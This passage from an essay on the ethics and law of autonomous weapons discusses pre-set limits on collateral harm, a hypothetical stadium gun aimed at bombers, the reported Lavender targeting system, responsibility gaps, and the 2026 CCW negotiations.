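Surveys can still correct philosophers who guess what most people think. For example, a survey could test McMahan's six-to-one ratio. But even if nearly everyone accepted four to one, the woman in the queue could object that their opinion shouldn't decide what happens to her.

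### What these experiments leave out

A soldier's judgement about who is an enemy can also affect how he judges collateral harm. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* describes five experiments in which 2,204 people considered whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if it would also kill a bystander. People tended to assume that an unidentified bystander was an enemy, which made them less concerned about killing him. At the stadium, a marksman who mistook the woman beside the bomber for an accomplice might not count her death as collateral harm.

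None of the experiments described above measures both selection of the wrong target and harm to bystanders in a fast decision about a single attacker. The officers and lawyers were told who or what the target was, the language models chose from a labelled list, and members of the public read about the risk of misidentification instead of identifying anyone themselves.

Testing the two skills separately could be misleading, because a dense crowd makes both harder. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of scenes with few people and 41 per cent of crowded ones. If one test scene in ten is crowded, its average error rate is 5 per cent. But a gun above a packed gate would work almost entirely in crowded scenes, so its error rate there would be close to 41 per cent.

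A better experiment would show guards and machines the same videos of queues and give them two seconds to decide whether to fire. Most videos would show no attacker, and some would show a bomber with a child behind them. Researchers would record missed attackers and bystanders hit as well as wrong selections, because a guard who never fired would make no wrong selections but would miss every bomber.

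Even this would be hard to make realistic. If one video in ten showed a bomber, volunteers would learn to expect bombers and might shoot more readily than a guard who will probably never see one. But if only one spectator in 500 million were a bomber, as in the earlier example, a volunteer who spent two seconds on each person would need more than 30 years without a break to see that many.

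## Judging in advance: pre-set limits, human control and responsibility

Once the gun above the gates has selected a man, nobody has time to weigh the danger to the people in the queue. People could do much of that weighing days earlier by setting a limit on expected collateral harm, above which the gun must not fire. The gun would then only have to estimate the harm and compare it with the limit.

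Zając makes a detailed case for this approach. He agrees with critics that software without human-level intelligence cannot judge whether harm is excessive, because that requires understanding the social and moral world. But like Heller, he thinks the people who program and command autonomous weapons make the decisions. He therefore asks whether people can sometimes judge proportionality in advance, so that the weapon doesn't have to.

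### Three ways to judge beforehand

The simplest solution is to use the weapon only where it cannot harm civilians. Zając thinks this covers most fighting at sea, almost all fighting in the air and some on land, for example in deserts, jungles and fortified zones. Elsewhere, commanders could mark out an area and a period in which no civilians would be present. The weapon would not fire if the expected damage were more than negligible. One felled tree in a dense forest or a pothole in a country road would count as negligible. The same fighter jet could fly autonomously where there were no civilians and carry a pilot on complicated ground attacks.

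His second solution is for a strike on one particular target. A commander who knows why the target matters decides how much collateral harm would be excessive and sets the weapon's limit accordingly. Zając says armed forces already carry out targeted strikes this way. A pilot often doesn't know what a target is worth, so he follows a limit his superiors set. In Zając's view, replacing the pilot with a machine that follows the same limit makes no moral difference.

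That may be too hasty. He quotes advice that pilots and junior officers should not halt such an attack on their own unless the collateral harm is extreme or unconscionable. A pilot can recognise that an attack is unconscionable even if no one foresaw the case and the expected deaths are within his limit, but a machine could do so only if someone had thought of the case beforehand.

Judgements made in advance can also become outdated. A railway line that supplies the enemy today will probably be just as important tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may stop mattering within an hour. Zając therefore wants the weapon to strike within the time a human pilot would take, usually hours and perhaps a day. He compares a weapon that nobody can reach after its target has lost its value to a submarine crew acting on old orders because they are out of contact.

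The third solution, which its critics call a "price tag", sets a limit for a whole class of equipment. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths would be acceptable for destroying, say, an enemy tank in one sector of the front. The weapon could then search that sector and attack any tank it found if the expected harm was within the limit. If communications allowed, it could instead send its estimate of the harm to a commander and wait for a decision.

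This works only if every target in the class has some minimum value. Zając argues that destroying a tank nearly always weakens the enemy. A particular tank may be worth much more, perhaps because it is blocking a main road, but the weapon cannot detect this and would treat the extra value as zero. It would therefore not carry out some attacks that a well-informed soldier could justify. He admits that the minimum value disappears if the enemy is about to surrender, and that the weapon may waste a shot on a tank its crew has abandoned. He replies that soldiers make these mistakes too, and that commanders have to allow for how often the weapon makes them.

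### Can anyone price a target in advance?

The legal scholar Marcus Wagner says that nobody can determine beforehand what destroying a radar station will be worth at a particular moment. Zając replies that this is true if "beforehand" means before the war, but usually false if it means a few hours before the attack, since otherwise nobody could use artillery or torpedoes, which take time to reach their targets. Those examples prove little because a shell lands within minutes, and a better one is a pilot who takes off hours after receiving his orders.

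Daniele Amoroso objects that price tags would trivialise proportionality by reducing it to a matter of quantity. He cites Wagner, and also Louise Doswald-Beck, who wrote that it is impossible to say a factory "is worth x civilians". Zając accepts that nobody could defend an exact figure such as 241. But he thinks reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is nearly always excessive and that killing one usually is not. If people could not agree even on that, he says, commanders and judges could not assess proportionality at all.

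This answers Doswald-Beck, but a programmer still has to enter a number between one and 100, a range over which the officers and academics in the earlier experiment disagreed widely. Zając expects that his weapons would also satisfy Haque's stricter rule, which forbids any attack that is not clearly proportionate. That is plausible only if commanders choose limits near the bottom of the range, where few people would call the harm excessive.

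Amoroso also argues that a pre-set limit leaves no room for a careful estimate, which should consider who the civilians are and how they will be affected later, for instance if the water supply fails. He believes some lives, such as children's, should count for more. Zając rejects this weighting because ranking civilians is more likely to make some of them seem acceptable targets than to protect the others. To account for later effects, he relies on the stored locations of power plants and similar sites mentioned earlier.

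Zając answers the objection that following a formula is inhuman by pointing out that doctors do it in emergencies, and that few people would have wanted local physicians to hand out COVID vaccines by intuition. The comparison supports consistent rules, but a vaccine formula decides whom to help first, and a doctor applying it can see when the patient in front of her doesn't match the file.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons, in which commanders authorise certain actions before a mission. It is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, which records what treatment someone wants if she later becomes unable to decide. Commanders would first train with the weapon and watch simulations. During this preparation, a fast system would be slowed down so that they could think through each decision, and a slow one would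 be sped up so that they did not lose concentration.

At the stadium, this would let the organisers spend an hour considering a scene that will last two seconds. They could argue about the steward who throws his arms around the suspect, and change the program if they disliked what it did. But the medical comparison fails on consent, because a patient writes a directive about her own body, while the organisers would be writing one about a woman who has never heard of it.

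### Setting a limit for the bomber

Suppose police learn on Friday that a man they can name will bring a bomb to Saturday's match. They have photographs of him and know roughly how big the bomb is. The second solution suits this case fairly well, because someone can decide before the match how important it is to stop him and how much danger to the people in the queue would be too much.

Even here, a single fixed limit on expected bystander deaths is not enough. If the shot is expected to save 40 lives, McMahan's strict ratio of six lives saved for each bystander killed would allow about six expected deaths. But if the gun detects the man in the car park, with only five people in range of his bomb, a shot with an 80 per cent chance of stopping him is expected to save at most four lives. The same ratio then allows only about 0.7 expected deaths. A gun with a limit of six could therefore kill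 more people than it saved.

The organisers could enter the ratio instead of a number. But the gun would then have to estimate how many people the bomb would kill as well as how many the bullet might hit, whereas Zając's proposal depends on people judging the value of the attack. The organisers could also prepare a table of limits for different parts of the grounds. People would then still make that judgement, but crudely.

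The proportionality judgement also goes out of date much faster for a bomber than for a railway line. The reason for shooting him can disappear in a second if he takes his hand off the switch or a guard grabs his wrists. A limit set in advance would need to include conditions that cancel it, such as his not carrying the bomb, and it would be of little use if the gun could not detect them.

None of the three solutions fits an unexpected bomber well. The gates are full of civilians, which rules out the first. Nobody has identified him beforehand, so no limit can be assigned to him as a particular target. The operator does not know how dense the crowd around the bomber will be or how many people his bomb could kill.

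Zając's minimum value suits tanks better than it suits the class "people carrying bombs". A tank is recognisable and is still a tank after its crew leaves, but the gun has to infer from a bulge or a wire that someone is carrying a bomb. At a match with one bomber, about 98 per cent of the first scanner's alerts pick out people who are not carrying one and so have no minimum value as targets. Shooting a man with a medical pump kills someone who should have been left alone, which is a worse mistake than wasting a missile on an abandoned tank.

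Allowing fewer bystander deaths per life saved would not solve this. If an alert is right 1.9 per cent of the time, the expected number of lives saved falls from 40 to 0.76. At one bystander death per six lives saved, the limit would then be about 0.13 expected bystander deaths. A gun with a clear line of fire could easily stay under that limit while shooting a man who is almost certainly innocent. A limit on collateral harm covers only harm to people around the target, so the organisers would also have to fix in advance how strong the evidence against the target must be.

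### What a limit of zero would cost

A cautious organiser might set the limit at zero bystander deaths. Taken literally, this would stop the gun from ever firing near people, since any bullet could ricochet. A workable limit would let the gun fire when the chance of hitting a bystander was negligible, for example when the man had stepped clear of the queue and had a concrete wall behind him.

Suppose 100 stadiums each have one real bomber, who can kill 50 people. The guns identify all 100 bombers correctly. Twenty of them step clear of the crowd at some point, and the other 80 stay in it, where a shot would kill half a bystander on average. A shot has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the bomb. Assume for now that there are no guards.

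| Limit on expected bystander deaths | Bombers the guns shoot | Lives saved | Bystanders the guns kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 4,500 | 40 |
| Zero | 20 | 900 | 0 |

The zero limit spares 40 bystanders but loses 3,600 lives that the guns could have saved, or 90 for each bystander spared. If guards would stop 70 per cent of the bombers anyway without killing anyone, each shot into the crowd saves ten extra lives. The zero limit then loses 800 lives, or 20 for each bystander spared, which is still well above McMahan's ratio of six. Someone who accepts his reasoning and is sure of the target should therefore not choose zero.

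A rule that the gun never fires near bystanders also becomes more harmful once bombers know about it. They will stay close to bystanders, and fewer than 20 in 100 will move away from them.

Doubt about the target makes a zero limit look better, but the limit protects only some of the people at risk. The first scanner raised about 50 false alerts at each match. If 40 of those people are in the queue and ten are standing alone, a gun that fired at every alert the zero limit allowed would spare the 40 and the people beside them. It would shoot the other ten because they have no bystanders near them, which would make walking alone more dangerous than walking in a group.

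The organisers could create clear shots by redesigning the entrance so that each spectator walks alone down a walled corridor. If that took 20 seconds, 50,000 people would need about 278 hours to pass through one corridor, or just under three hours with 100 of them. This applies the first solution to a few metres of ground. The corridors would also give the cameras a better view and give a guard behind a screen time to ask the man to open his coat, which would reduce the need for the gun. The crowd waiting to enter the corridors would still be exposed.

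### A limit in use: Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army let officers treat its output almost as an order after a check of a sample found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly making sure it was a man.

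The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army's pre-set limits allowed a strike to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Software estimated how many people were in a house partly from how many had lived there before the war and how many seemed to have left the neighbourhood.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that commanders assessed proportionality case by case.

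In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of Hamas's attack, had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on a militant, even a low-ranking one. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said its forces had acted lawfully. The report strongly supports the claim about the limits but does not establish how often Lavender was wrong.

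People approved those strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. But a person who has 20 seconds and checks only the target's sex adds little judgement. The officers' account also shows what can happen when an error rate is combined with a generous limit on bystander deaths. If one in ten people was marked by mistake, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 mistakes. At that rate, ten strikes that each killed the full 15 bystanders allowed would kill nine militants, one man marked by mistake and 150 bystanders.

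It also weakens the hope that judging in advance will make people more careful. The officials who set a limit do not see the families it will affect, and they may set it when they are angriest. But a pre-set limit does leave a record of who chose it, and journalists could ask the army about this one.

### Who answers for a wrong shot?

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft with advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be blamed for the machine's attack, a problem now known as the responsibility gap.

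He considers the programmers first. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, it may also do things they could not predict, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

The commander seems a better candidate to hold responsible, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are only slightly unpredictable. But he thinks that the more a machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish an officer who did not control the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who can act independently of his commander without being fully responsible for his actions.

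Sparrow sees this as a reason not to use such weapons at all. He argues that we owe even our enemies someone who can be held responsible for killing them, and that their families are entitled to know who did it and why.

The gap is narrower than it first appears, because the stadium gun follows a fixed program and its owners can measure how often it flags innocent people. By Sparrow's own standard, that makes it closer to artillery than to a child soldier. Miller goes further and denies that unpredictability creates a moral gap. Leaders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon might kill the wrong people and used it anyway are responsible when it does, even if they did not choose the victims.

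Sparrow could reply that this makes the leaders responsible for taking a risk, which differs from being responsible for a particular killing. Two operators might switch on identical guns, and only one gun might shoot an innocent man. If the operators are equally blameworthy, it is unclear who answers for that death. The man's family could reasonably accept an explanation of the decision to install the gun, as long as somebody is required to give it.

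Often many people share that decision. Miller describes a drone strike on a man laying a roadside bomb, in which a soldier reports him, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each intends to do his part toward a shared aim. On Miller's account of collective responsibility, each is individually responsible for his part and jointly responsible with the others for the death, and this joint responsibility is not divided into shares so small that everyone is nearly innocent.

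Miller also thinks institutions can close legal gaps by designing jobs so that particular people must answer for particular decisions. Where many small failures add up to a disaster, he would allow criminal liability for the whole unit, with heavier penalties for commanders than for subordinates. People who failed to stop or report the others could be liable too.

At the stadium, the developer who chose the evidence threshold, the tester who approved the gun and the organiser who set the limit would be jointly responsible if the gun shot a man with a medical pump. Miller's account works less well for a company that sold the cameras without knowing about the gun, because it never shared the aim of shooting bombers. The company may have been careless, but that would be a separate complaint.

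In Miller's case of the single attacker near civilians, those who decide whether to use the weapon are also responsible for the results of not using it. The people who set its limit are likewise responsible for what it fails to do. If the organisers choose a limit of zero and a bomber kills 50 people in the queue, they will have to defend that choice to the victims' families.

Killings by people can also leave a gap in responsibility, as the death of Jean Charles de Menezes did. An autonomous weapon need not widen that gap if the organisers record beforehand who chose each setting and on what evidence.

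### The Geneva text of September 2026

Governments have been discussing who must exercise judgement, and when, in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the treaty's expert group asked whether people could exercise judgement indirectly, before a system selects its target. People do this when they set a system's limits in advance.

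The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair presented it a few days later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and said that it requires control and human judgement so that the use of these weapons complies with the law applicable in armed conflict. The chair said the report also specifies how people exercise that control and judgement, and contains measures on risk reduction and accountability.

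An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what such control might involve. States were to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon could make on its own. They were also to prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and to ensure they could deactivate it in time. People would do nearly all of this before the weapon selects anyone.

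The word order in the final version caused some argument. Drafts had referred to "human judgement and control", and Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" tied to both nouns. The final version changed this to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. On that reading, an army could satisfy the wording by judging in advance.

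Human Rights Watch reports that the last negotiations removed any mention of design and development, ethical considerations, and whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The final version is also narrower, covering the law of war rather than international law in general. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

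Dropping predictability and reliability from the text matters most for a pre-set limit. If the gun's estimate of the harm is unreliable, a limit of 0.5 deaths does not assure that the real figure is anywhere near 0.5. The law of war already forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit, so armies may not ignore the problem, but the text gives them less detailed instructions than it could have. Dropping other branches of international law matters for the stadium because human rights law governs the use of force there in peacetime.

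### Should these weapons target people at all?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban weapons like the stadium gun, which would make limits for it unnecessary. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes a ban on developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. An earlier draft contained a restriction similar to the second one, but the July draft left it out.

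The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapon might kill civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to criminals and terrorists, and to police forces, where their use would probably violate the rule that officers may use force only as a last resort.

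Its reasoning about objects supports the doubts about assigning bombers a fixed value in advance. A warship remains a military target, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. A person's status can change even more easily, since a fighter becomes a protected person when he surrenders.

Russia rejects additional restrictions. It told the September meeting that existing law covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The strongest argument against a ban on targeting people is the rare case in which only a machine could stop a bomber. The ICRC's rule would forbid the machine from firing even with perfect evidence. Supporters of the rule can answer that lawmakers have to consider all the guns that would be built for such a case and what they would do in other situations.

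### The November 2026 decision

The convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report that WFTV carried. Anews reports that the expert group can recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol.

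The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a significant achievement, though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people. It pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty in 2028.
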